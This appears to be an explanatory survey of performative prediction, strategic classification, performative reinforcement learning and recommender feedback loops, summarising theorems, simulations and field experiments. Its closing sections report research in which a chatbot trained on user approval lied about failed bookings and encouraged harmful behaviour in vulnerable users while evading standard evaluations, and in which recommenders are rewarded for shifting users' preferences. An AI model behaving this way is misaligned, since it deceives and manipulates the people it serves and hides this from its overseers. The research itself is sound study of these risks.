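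### When retraining still converges

Brown and colleagues assume that the transition map is *jointly sensitive*, meaning that for any two distributions and any two models,

W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε · W₁(d, d′) + ε · ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is below 1, a population that keeps receiving the same model settles on a distribution that depends only on that model. This rules out states that the population cannot leave. If the loss is also γ-strongly convex and β-smooth, retraining converges to a unique stable pair whenever

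ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

This follows from comparing two populations whose data differ by some distance. Retraining fits them with models that differ by at most β/γ times that distance. In the next round, the populations' memory preserves at most ε times the distance between their data, and their reaction to the models adds at most ε times the distance between the models. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between the populations by at most ε(1 + β/γ).

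When β equals γ, this lowers the limit on ε from 1 to 1/2. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome. Under squared loss, retraining sets θ equal to d, so the next outcome is 1 + 2εd. At ε = 0.6, the updates grow by 20% a round. If a model stays in place, reactions accumulate, and the data eventually move by as much as ε/(1 − ε) per unit of change in the model, which is 1.5 at ε = 0.6. Substituting this long-run sensitivity for ε in the original contraction condition gives the new one.

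The optimal model is now the one with the lowest loss on the data that its continued deployment would eventually produce. Brown and colleagues prove that this model lies within 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)) of the stable model, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. They also acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity.

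### Groups that react at different times

Some loan applicants learn about a bank's new criteria sooner than others. Brown and colleagues represent this with k equal groups, where the first reacts to the current model, the second to the previous model, and so on back to the model from k − 1 rounds ago. They prove that retraining converges if εβ/γ is below 1, where ε is now the sensitivity of each group's full reaction, so these delays don't make the original condition stricter.

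The simulation had three such groups, each starting as a copy of the same 18,357 credit records. Retraining every round always settled in fewer rounds than waiting for all the groups to catch up, but at the two weaker feedback strengths it used more retrainings. At those strengths, the models were accurate well before they stopped changing, so good accuracy did not mean they had converged. At the middle strength, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions over the first ten rounds than the slowest, and waiting narrowed this gap only to 2.09%.

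### Slow response in the running example

Suppose that in each round the population moves a fraction r of the way to its full reaction:

yₜ = (1 − r)yₜ₋₁ + r(a + bθₜ).

Retraining sets θₜ to the last outcome, yₜ₋₁. The fixed point is still a/(1 − b), but each round now multiplies the distance to it by

1 − r(1 − b).

The same formula applies to a learner that closes only part of the gap, except that the operator can choose the learner's step size but not r.

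With b = 1.5 and r = 0.1, the factor is 1.05, so the error takes about 14 rounds to double. The table compares this runaway loop with a convergent one for a new kind of video that nobody watches yet. In both cases a is 2 minutes, r is 0.1, and the site retrains weekly.

| Week | Minutes watched, b = 0.5 | Minutes watched, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 1.35 | 1.91 |
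| 13 | 1.95 | 3.54 |

After four weeks the two differ by 0.12 minutes. If the video gets 175 views a week and individual viewing times have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, chance alone moves the weekly average by about 0.15 minutes, so a four-week trial could easily miss the runaway.

A controlled experiment could miss it too. Raising the prediction by one minute for one week would add only 0.15 minutes of viewing, and an engineer who treated this as the value of b would conclude that the feedback was weak. If the site held the prediction at the higher level, the measured effect would first exceed one minute in the eleventh week.

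The ratio of successive updates, which Hardt uses to calculate b, would be 1.05 here instead of 1.5. Detecting the runaway from it would still be possible, but would require distinguishing an update of 0.20 minutes from one of 0.21. Hardt also shows that the ratio stops identifying the feedback when the environment itself changes. With an immediate response, a = 2 and b = 0.5, predictions run 0, 2, 3. If outside drift raises a to 3 before the second retraining, they run 0, 2, 4, and the ratio is 1 even though b is still 0.5.

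A slow response can also stabilise a loop. With b = −1.5 and an immediate response, the traffic forecast swings more and more widely. If drivers move only halfway to their full reaction each round (r = 0.5), the factor is −0.25 and the forecast converges quickly. With this b, it converges for any positive r below 0.8. But when b is above 1, the factor exceeds 1 for every positive r, so a slow response delays the runaway but doesn't prevent it.

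The joint sensitivity condition is too strict for slow populations because it uses one constant for both memory and reaction. At r = 0.1, 90% of the old distribution carries over, so ε is at least 0.9. This exceeds the limit of 1/2, yet retraining converges at b = 0.5. With separate constants, the condition becomes (1 − r) + r|b| < 1, which holds whenever |b| is below 1.

### Policies that change the rules

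A *Markov decision process* describes decisions made step by step. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy's *value* is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a constant factor per step. A discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon, H, of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps. *Reinforcement learning* searches for a policy with a high value.

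Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that stateful performative prediction can be described as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the current data distribution, the action is the choice of model, and the loss takes the place of the reward. A learner could in principle plan several deployments ahead, whereas retraining only fits the model to the latest data.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies environments where the deployed policy changes the transition probabilities and rewards. On the video site, the state might be a viewer's mood and the action the next video. Ordinary reinforcement learning can account for a dull video that makes the viewer more likely to leave, but it assumes that this likelihood is the same under every policy. Months of a policy that saves the best video for last might make viewers more patient, and so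 less likely to leave after a dull one.

A stable policy is the best policy for the environment it produces, while an optimal policy has the highest value when its effect on the environment is included. Mandal and colleagues show the difference in an environment with one state. Suppose a site shows an unfamiliar video with probability θ and a favourite otherwise. The unfamiliar video earns 0.5 − 0.2θ and the favourite earns 0.5 + 0.2θ, perhaps because variety keeps viewers from tiring of their favourites. The average reward is highest at θ = 1/4, where it is 0.525. But at that point the favourite earns 0.55 and the unfamiliar video earns 0.45, so retraining drops the unfamiliar video. The resulting policy is stable, but its average reward is 0.5.

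### Retraining with a regulariser

A policy's *occupancy* d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. Value is linear in these occupancies, so a tiny change in rewards can switch the best policy from one action to another. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a *regulariser*, (λ/2)‖d‖², from the value. It penalises policies that concentrate on a few states and actions, and makes the best policy change gradually as rewards change.

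Their convergence theorem assumes a finite number of states S, and that the learner observes each new environment exactly. It also assumes that rewards change by at most ε_R, and transition probabilities by at most ε_P, per unit of change in the occupancies. Repeated retraining then converges geometrically to a stable policy for the regularised objective if

λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_R + 5Sε_P) · H⁴.

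This can require a very large penalty. With 10 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 10 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ must exceed about 2 million. If no reward exceeds 1, the total value is at most 10, but the penalty is at least 2.5 million for every policy. The rewards would then have almost no effect on the regularised optimum, which would be a policy that spreads actions as evenly as possible.

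The requirement was much milder in simulations, where a learner steered an actor across a grid and other agents could override its moves. With λ = 1, retraining did not settle when the other agents reacted very sharply to the learner's policy. When they reacted less sharply, retraining settled once λ was large enough.

When the learner has only recorded trajectories, the theorem also requires *coverage*, meaning that the actions the next policy will rely on must occur often enough under the deployed policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to environments with very many states, provided that rewards and transitions are linear in a limited set of features. It keeps the regulariser and, for finite data, a coverage condition.

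### Gradual change, corrupted data and optimal policies

In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let the new environment depend on both the current policy and the previous environment. They use separate constants for the dependence on the previous environment (memory) and on the current policy (reaction), and assume that both are below 1. Their theorems also require a finite number of states, a strong enough regulariser and, when learning from samples, data with sufficient coverage.

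One study compares three methods: retraining every round, retraining every k rounds on the last round's data, and retraining every k rounds on data from all k rounds, weighted toward recent ones. For the two delayed methods, the required λ shrinks as the reaction to the policy weakens, even if memory is strong. In a grid simulation, another agent moved either 50% or 15% of the way to its new response each round. Combining data from three rounds converged fastest at both speeds, because old data remain informative when the environment changes slowly.

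Some of the data may also be false, for instance because fake accounts generated them. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) studies the case where an adversary can arbitrarily alter rewards and next states in a fraction of the records. Its method estimates how the objective changes with each occupancy by discarding the values furthest from the median and averaging the rest. The error caused by corruption then grows with the square root of the corrupted fraction. The proof assumes bounded sensitivity, enough data, coverage of every state and action, and corruption of less than half of each batch. In a grid simulation with 1% of the records corrupted, retraining with plain averaging oscillated more as the false rewards grew, while the robust method was nearly unaffected.

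All these methods seek stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time method for finding an optimal policy. The method evaluates pairs of slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces, and uses the differences in value to update the current policy.

The guarantee requires rewards and transitions to change smoothly with the policy, and every policy to visit every state with at least some minimum frequency. It also requires a regulariser that favours random choices and is strong enough to outweigh the environment's sensitivity to the policy. The resulting policy therefore maximises the regularised value, and may be more random than the policy with the highest reward. Halving the error takes roughly 16 times as many policy evaluations. The method also assumes that the environment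 responds immediately. In the slow example with r = 0.1, a one-round comparison would capture only a tenth of the eventual change in viewing times.

### Mixing policies

Farina and Perdomo showed that, in prediction, a mixture of models from a no-regret learner is approximately stable however the data respond. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) proves that this result extends only partly to reinforcement learning, where rewards can still change in any way but changes in transitions must be restricted.

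A mixture is *globally stable* if no single policy would do better on average in the environments that the mixture's policies produce. A simplified case of Mandal's counterexample has two stages, each with a safe action and a fatal action. Action 1 is always the safe one in environment A, and action 2 is always the safe one in environment B. The reward for surviving never changes, but each deployed policy produces whichever environment it is less likely to survive.

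No policy survives more than 25% of the time. A policy that chooses action 1 with probabilities p and q at the two stages survives with probability pq in A and (1 − p)(1 − q) in B, and the smaller of these is at most 1/4. Any mixture produces one of the two environments at least half the time, so either "always 1" or "always 2" would survive at least 50% of the time in those same environments. Every mixture therefore falls at least 25 percentage points short of the better of these two policies.

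*Local stability* is easier to achieve. It weights each improvement by how often the deployed policy reaches that state, without accounting for how an alternative policy would change which states come up. In the two-stage example, a policy that chooses at random reaches the second stage only half the time, so this weighting understates the benefit of being right twice. Mandal gives an algorithm whose shortfall from local stability shrinks as 1/√T for any environment, even one whose response jumps. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards.

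For global stability, Mandal assumes that every policy's transition probabilities stay within a distance ω of a common reference, though they may change abruptly within that range. A similar algorithm reduces the shortfall to at most the discount factor times ωH³. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ω = 0.01, this limit is 9, out of a maximum possible value of 10.

The counterexample implies a minimum shortfall of order ω² even with unlimited data. Mandal also proves a larger minimum, proportional to ω, but only for learners with few trajectories (at most 83 with 20 actions and ω = 0.1). All of these results assume that the environment reacts to each policy as the operator draws it from the mixture. The theory doesn't cover viewers whose habits form over months, who would react to the mixture as a whole.

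## Users and adversaries who adapt to each new version

Some people change their data on purpose to get a better decision. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, introduced the standard model of this behaviour. An institution publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Each person knows the rule and can alter their features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). They choose x′ to maximise

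f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected person changes their features only if they can reach an accepted set for a cost below 2. The institution wants its decisions to be right about people's original features.

In Hardt and colleagues' example, a school finds that children from homes with many books do well, so it starts counting books when it selects students. Parents can then fill an attic with books nobody reads. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that self-induced shift includes more than manipulation. For example, drivers who avoid a road after a traffic forecast aren't trying to manipulate anything.

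*Gaming* changes a feature but not the outcome it was supposed to predict, as when someone buys books and doesn't read them, while *improvement* changes both. In *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), people improve by changing a feature that affects the outcome, and game by changing one that is only correlated with it. An exam can prompt either, and Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, note that it may lead students to learn something useful. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), the choice depends largely on how hard it is to improve. If improvement is easy, some people improve, while others close to the threshold may still prefer to game. If it is hard enough, everyone who responds to the rule games it.

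### A cutoff that applicants can game

Suppose loan applicants with a true score of 5 or more will repay and the rest will not. Anyone can raise their reported score by up to 2 points without becoming more likely to repay. The lender starts with a cutoff of 5. Applicants don't know exactly where the cutoff is, so they all add 2 points, and everyone with a true score of 3 or more gets a loan. The lender then finds that borrowers who reported scores below 7 defaulted and the rest repaid. Retraining moves the cutoff to 7, which sorts everyone correctly even though every report is inflated.

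*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves a general version of this step. If everyone has the same cost function for changing their features, the best linear rule for gamed features is the best one for ungamed features, with the cutoff raised by the most that anyone would find worth adding to their score.

Under the higher cutoff, qualified applicants with true scores between 5 and 7 must inflate their reports to get a loan. If each point of inflation costs 1 and their scores are evenly spread, their average cost is 1. Unqualified applicants who know the cutoff bear no cost, because they can't reach it and so don't inflate their reports.

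The cutoff of 7 may not last. Once applicants know it, those with true scores between 5 and 7 report exactly 7, and everyone else reports honestly. No reports fall between 5 and 7, so any cutoff in that gap fits the log perfectly. A method that places the cutoff halfway across the gap would set it at 6 and admit everyone with a true score of 4 or more. A lender that sees repayments only from the people it accepts would see no defaults and might decide to lower the cutoff. If the cutoff returns to 5, people with true scores from 3 upwards get in again and the cycle can restart.

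Retraining might never reach 7 if applicants know every cutoff exactly. At a published cutoff of 5, applicants with true scores between 3 and 5 all report exactly 5, while those above 5 report honestly. The lender therefore raises the cutoff just enough to exclude the cluster at 5, and the cluster moves up with it. If true scores are evenly spread, this continues until the cutoff is about 6, where half the people in the cluster are qualified. Rejecting the cluster would no longer reduce the number of mistakes, so the cutoff is stable there. It admits everyone with a true score of about 4 or more, although a cutoff of 7 would make no mistakes.

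If applicants could really improve by 2 points for the same cost, the original cutoff would be right. People with true scores between 3 and 5 would raise them to 5 and repay their loans. Their reports would look just like gamed ones, and the lender could tell them apart only by who repaid. A lender that moved the cutoff to 7 to guard against gaming would discourage these applicants from improving.

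No cutoff sorts everyone correctly if people differ in their ability to game the score. Suppose applicants are qualified if their true score is at least 5, half can add 2 points and half can add none, and true scores are evenly spread in both groups. A cutoff of 5 admits unqualified people who inflate their scores, and a cutoff of 7 rejects qualified people who can't. Every cutoff from 5 to 7 produces the same number of errors, so moving it within that range only changes who is misclassified.

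A lender can also remove the incentive to inflate scores by making acceptance partly random. Suppose the chance of a loan rises steadily from zero at a score of 4 to certainty at 6. An extra point then adds at most 50 percentage points to the chance of acceptance, which is worth no more than the 1 it costs, so nobody gains by inflating. However, the lender makes the wrong decision for a quarter of the applicants between 4 and 6. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) cites a 2020 proof by Braverman and Garg that, for a single score, randomness can improve accuracy, and that people are better off not manipulating under the best random rule.

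### Who leads and who follows

Most work on strategic classification assumes that an institution leads by committing to a rule and that people follow by responding to it at once. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) shows that which side leads depends on which updates faster. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write messages to get past that filter, so the filter leads. If the operator retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers lead, and they do best by choosing the messages that produce the retrained filter most favourable to them.

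Ride-hailing drivers have exploited a fast pricing algorithm. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study by Möhlmann and Zalmanson, who observed drivers logging off together so that the algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares. The drivers then logged back on.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that an institution can choose the order of play by how fast it updates its model. If it updates slowly enough for people to adapt fully, and tests small random changes to its rule, it can approach the optimal model when the loss after people's response is convex. If it updates much faster than people do, the process approaches the outcome that is best for people when they move first. These results describe the long run, and the simulations ran for 50,000 updates of the slower side, which would take about 960 years at one update a week.

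Both sides can do better when people lead. In one of the paper's examples, an institution fits a linear regression, and everyone can shift their features by up to 2 units to raise their predicted outcome. If people lead and shift by m, refitting gives the shifted features less weight, and the average prediction rises by m/(1 + m²), with the strength of the true relationship set to 1. This gain is largest at m = 1, so people stop there and gain 0.5. If the institution leads, it expects people to shift by the full 2 units and gives the features little weight, so people make the full shift but gain only 0.4. The institution's loss, excluding random noise, is 0.4 when it leads and 0.25 when people lead.

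This example depends on a regression with no constant term. If the regression had one, the institution could subtract a shift that was the same for everybody, and neither side would gain or lose from it. The paper also proves that, in a logistic regression where only people with the unfavourable outcome alter their features, both sides do at least as well when people lead. But both results treat the population as a single player. One applicant among thousands has no noticeable effect on the next rule and would still gain by inflating as much as possible, so people may need to coordinate, as the drivers did, to benefit from leading.

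An institution can learn a good rule from people's altered features even if it doesn't know how hard it is for people to change them. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) give an efficient method for a broad family of cost functions. They measure its performance by "Stackelberg regret", a form of policy regret. Their guarantee assumes that people respond only to the current rule, so it doesn't cover adversaries with unlimited memory.

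### How hard it is to compute the best rule

Even an institution that knows everyone's costs and original features may be unable to compute the best rule. The difficulty depends on the structure of the costs. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for *separable* costs, which have the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}.

Book buying fits this form, because the cost of going from 50 books to 100 is the price of 100 books minus the price of 50. A rejected person moves to the accepted profile with the lowest c₂, whatever their starting point. Who gets in therefore depends only on that lowest value, so the institution can find the best rule by searching over a single number.

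With general cost functions, different people can reach different profiles. Accepting one profile admits everyone who can easily reach it, qualified or not, and the groups who can reach different profiles overlap. Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal rule is then *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method that worked in every case would also quickly solve a large class of famously difficult problems. The proof turns a logic puzzle into an admissions problem in which the institution can exceed a certain accuracy only if the puzzle has a solution.

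An institution might settle for a rule that it cannot improve by changing the decision for any single profile. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding even such a rule is *PLS-hard*. PLS is a class of problems that one can solve by making small improvements until none remain. This search always ends, but it may take exponentially many steps, and no known fast method works in every case. Like their result on stable models, this is a worst-case result, and an institution whose applicants have roughly separable costs could avoid the difficulty.

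### A field experiment in Kenya

The theory assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested how real people respond. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded each owner's phone use. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which use such data to decide who gets a loan.

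Each week the researchers randomly assigned each participant either a control payment that didn't depend on phone use or a payment for one behaviour, such as a few shillings for each text sent in the evening. This let them measure how easily people could change each behaviour. One more US cent per text raised the number of texts sent by about 25 a week, though the estimate is imprecise, while one more cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only about 0.5. The most adaptable tenth of participants found it at least twice as easy to change their behaviour as the least adaptable tenth.

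In the last stage, the app paid people according to what it predicted about them, for example up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted a high income. Some participants faced a standard rule fitted to behaviour in the control weeks, while others faced a robust rule fitted to how the researchers expected people to behave once they responded to it. The standard income rule paid for outgoing calls and incoming texts and deducted money for outgoing texts. The robust rule left out incoming texts, reduced the deduction for outgoing ones and added a deduction for evening texts.

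*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* also randomised whether people saw the rule. Those who did got the formula in plain language and sliders for calculating their payment, according to its 2026 online appendix. The table shows the typical error, which is the root-mean-square difference between what the app paid people and what they should have received given their actual characteristics.

| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
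|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule had an error 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reported estimates of 17% and 6% for these two increases.

People who didn't know the rule often guessed wrong. When the app told them only what it was trying to predict, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against the direction the rule rewarded. When they saw the formula, 75% went in the rewarded direction, although most of these individual estimates were too imprecise to be significant. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) cites this misdirected effort as a reason to doubt the standard model, in which everyone knows the rule and responds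 perfectly. The experimenters' own model also overestimated manipulation. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, but the actual error was $4.64. For the robust rule, it predicted $4.02, which was close to the actual $4.13.

The experiment did not test repeated retraining on manipulated data, but Björkegren and colleagues simulated it separately, with three behaviours and a population in which half the people could manipulate ten times as easily as the rest. Retraining alternated between two rules and was still doing so after 1,000 rounds. Each rule had a low average squared error on the data it was trained on, 0.25 for one and 1.9 for the other, but the errors rose to about 4,200 and 1,500 once people responded. A rule that anticipated the response had an error of 6.9. The researchers chose these settings to show how badly retraining can fail, so the size of the gap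 is weak evidence about actual lenders.

In Kenya, keeping the rule secret worked about as well as robust design, but participants had only a week to work out each rule. A rule is harder to keep secret for longer because, as Hardt and colleagues note, outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. People may also get better at guessing. *How Strategic Agents Respond* models applicants who ask a language model how to divide their effort among features, and good advice would let them respond to a secret rule more as they would to a disclosed one.

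### How much a platform can move people

While the Kenyan study measured how individual behaviours respond to payment, *performative power* measures how far a platform can change its users' behaviour overall. It is the largest change in users' data, averaged over all users, that the platform could cause with any single action available to it, such as a change to its ranking.

In the loan example, suppose true scores are evenly spread between 0 and 10 and everyone knows the cutoff. Moving it from 5 to 7 changes the reports of applicants with true scores between 3 and 7, who are 40% of the population. Their reports rise or fall by 1 point on average, so the lender's performative power is at least 0.4 points per applicant.

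Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect performative power to the difference between learning and steering. A small firm whose customers ignore its predictions can lower its loss only by learning, while a platform with high performative power can also steer. They suggest that antitrust investigators could use the measure because it doesn't require defining a market or observing prices.

In 2024, Mendler-Dünner led an experiment to look for such power in search engines. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. Because the rearrangement was random, differences in clicks between arrangements measured the effect of position and not the quality of the pages. The top result lost a large share of its clicks when it was moved down one place. The experiment measured the immediate response of searchers, but not the slower response of websites competing for the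 top positions. Björkegren and colleagues note that companies spend many millions of dollars a year altering their sites to rank higher. In these models, people change their behaviour but not their aims, although a platform may also change what its users want.

### Spam and fraud

Spammers and fraudsters work against the system, and they respond to each retrained filter by changing what they send. Suppose spammers have two templates, and a filter can block only one without also blocking too much ordinary mail. If the filter stays in place, spammers switch to the other template and all their messages get through. If the operator retrains every two hours and spammers switch once a week, spam gets through for 2 of the week's 168 hours, or about 1% of the time. This assumes that two hours of mail are enough to learn the new template. Zrnic and colleagues note that when one side's gain is exactly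 the other's loss, responding to the other side's move is never worse than moving first.

Faster updates help here, unlike with the receding target described earlier, because spammers need time to respond. That advantage disappears if spammers automate their own updates and adapt faster than the filter does. A filter retrained only on recent mail may also stop blocking templates that spammers have abandoned, because those templates no longer appear in the data, and spammers can then use them again. Developers of language models face a similar contest with users who look for new ways around safeguards after each update.

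An operator can depend less on speed by using features that spammers can't change without defeating their own purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for rating places, half of which were spam. They assumed that a spammer could easily change the number of words but would lose income by removing a link or a phone number. Their method outperformed a standard linear classifier even with a small amount of gaming, and even when its assumptions about how hard each feature is to change were partly wrong. However, they simulated the spammers' responses instead of observing real ones, and they describe the figures they used for the difficulty of changing each feature as rather arbitrary.

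Fraudsters can also study a system for months before exploiting it. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 news report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out how a digital lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Retraining corrects a rule only after it has made mistakes, which is too late to prevent a loss like this.

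## Whether training rewards a system for changing its users

A recommender can change what people want as well as what they do. Sometimes this is a side effect. If a video site shows more cookery because viewers click on it, the viewers may grow keener on cookery even though nothing in the training favours that result. In other cases, training selects for the change because versions of the system that shift people's tastes score better. Such a change can grow as training gets better at finding versions that produce it.

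Training selects for changing users only if three conditions hold. The system's actions must affect the people or situations it meets later, those people or situations must affect its measured success, and the training procedure must credit the earlier action with the later success. Suppose a gossip video is watched for one minute less than a documentary would be today, but gives the viewer a taste for gossip that adds two minutes of viewing tomorrow. Training favours recommending the gossip video only if it credits those two minutes to today's recommendation.

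Ordinary supervised retraining on logged data doesn't reward a system for steering viewers' tastes, though it may still shift them as a side effect. A standard bandit algorithm credits each choice only with its immediate reward, so it would show the documentary, which brings one more minute of viewing now. Reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0.9 also counts the two extra minutes the gossip brings at the next step. It values the gossip at −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 minutes more than the documentary, so it would show the gossip.

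Training includes both the learning algorithm and the way engineers choose between versions of a system. Suppose they try two versions on separate groups of viewers for a month and keep the one with more viewing in the final week. They may pick a version that changed viewers' tastes in the first three weeks, even if they trained both versions only on immediate clicks.

### Unit tests for a hidden incentive

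Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* how training can reward a system for changing its users. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve measured performance, and *hidden* from a learner if the learner would not learn the behaviour more often than chance, however much it trained. A change to the training procedure can reveal an incentive that was present but hidden.

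"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" presents two small problems, called unit tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first has no variance in the next round, which makes it easier to predict. That wrong prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. A learner fails the test if it accepts this extra error to make the next round easier.

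In the other test, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so a learner that ignores its effect on later rounds should defect. Frequent cooperation therefore counts as a failure.

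Ordinary gradient-based learners passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed, especially when replacement was frequent, although each learner still had the same short-sighted objective.

The outer loop caused failures even when it compared learners after every round using only that round's reward. Selection can favour cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too and earns 0, while a habitual defector earns −0.5. A different outer loop, which maximised total reward over an interval, produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round. Either a longer horizon or a correlation between present and past behaviour can therefore reveal the incentive.

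Correlation can reveal the incentive even without an outer loop. *Q-learning* keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With a discount factor of zero, it still cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. While it cooperates, an occasional defection earns 0.5 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once it switches to defecting, it earns −0.5 a round, which lowers the estimate until it goes back to cooperating. This happened only when the researchers started it in a particular way; otherwise it always learned to defect.

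Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round, so the benefit of cooperating goes to the next learner in that copy, which is a competitor under population-based training. Swapping brought cooperation close to its normal level in most settings, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and replacement after every round. With swapping, no Q-learning run became mostly cooperative.

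Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users were more likely to return if the top article interested them. Population-based training predicted clicks more accurately than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests more and altered the mix of users faster. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training caused more shift above about 60% accuracy and less below it. The researchers built the shift into the simulation, so the result shows only that the choice of training procedure can affect the size of the shift.

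Swapping learners between copies of the simulated news site did not noticeably reduce the shift. The copies had diverged, so after a swap a learner had to serve users who wanted different articles. A real platform would have the same difficulty, and would also need groups of users who don't influence one another.

### Penalising shifts in preference

Even if a platform hides the incentive to change users, its recommender may still change them as a side effect. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated one recommender that maximised immediate engagement and another that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. Both moved users' preferences towards a single point, though the first did so less.

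The researchers propose estimating such shifts before deployment. A model learns from past logs how users' preferences change with what they see, then simulates the same users under a new recommender. The designers compare the resulting preferences with the users' initial preferences and with those the users would develop under random recommendations. The *penalised* recommender maximises the sum of three scores, which value its chosen items by the preferences it induced, the initial preferences, and the preferences under random recommendations. The table gives the scores when the researchers used the simulation's true rules for how preferences change.

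| Recommender | By induced preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but users got nothing of value from it, judged by their initial preferences. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though it might matter more to a company that earns money from engagement.

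A real designer would have only the learned model of users. Under that model, penalised reinforcement learning scored higher than the unpenalised version, as it did under the true rules, but the unpenalised version's total was 8.91 instead of 6.33. A designer relying on the model would therefore underestimate the problem they were looking for. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences determine choices, and the researchers deliberately chose a simulation in which manipulation would be rewarded.

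### Chatbots trained on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies the same kind of incentive in chatbots. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, a second language model decided whether those users would give a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the next version on these ratings.

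When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, and when a booking tool failed, it claimed the booking had gone through. In a therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users vulnerable. These users approved of harmful encouragement, while the rest approved of sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent, and it treated the others properly.

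Such targeting is hard to find. If a chatbot misbehaved with only those 2%, a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no misconduct. Standard tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

The attempted fixes only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them.

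Most of these results show systems learning to exploit flawed ratings, which is different from being rewarded for changing their users. The therapy conversations lasted a single exchange, so there was no later exchange in which a changed user could respond differently. The advice setting comes closer to rewarding such changes, because the chatbot's first reply affected whether a user tried something harmful, such as smoking, and a pleasant first experience led to better ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks. This result covers only two steps, and training over as many as ten was too unstable to show a clear increase in harm.

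The simulation also can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough, and cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

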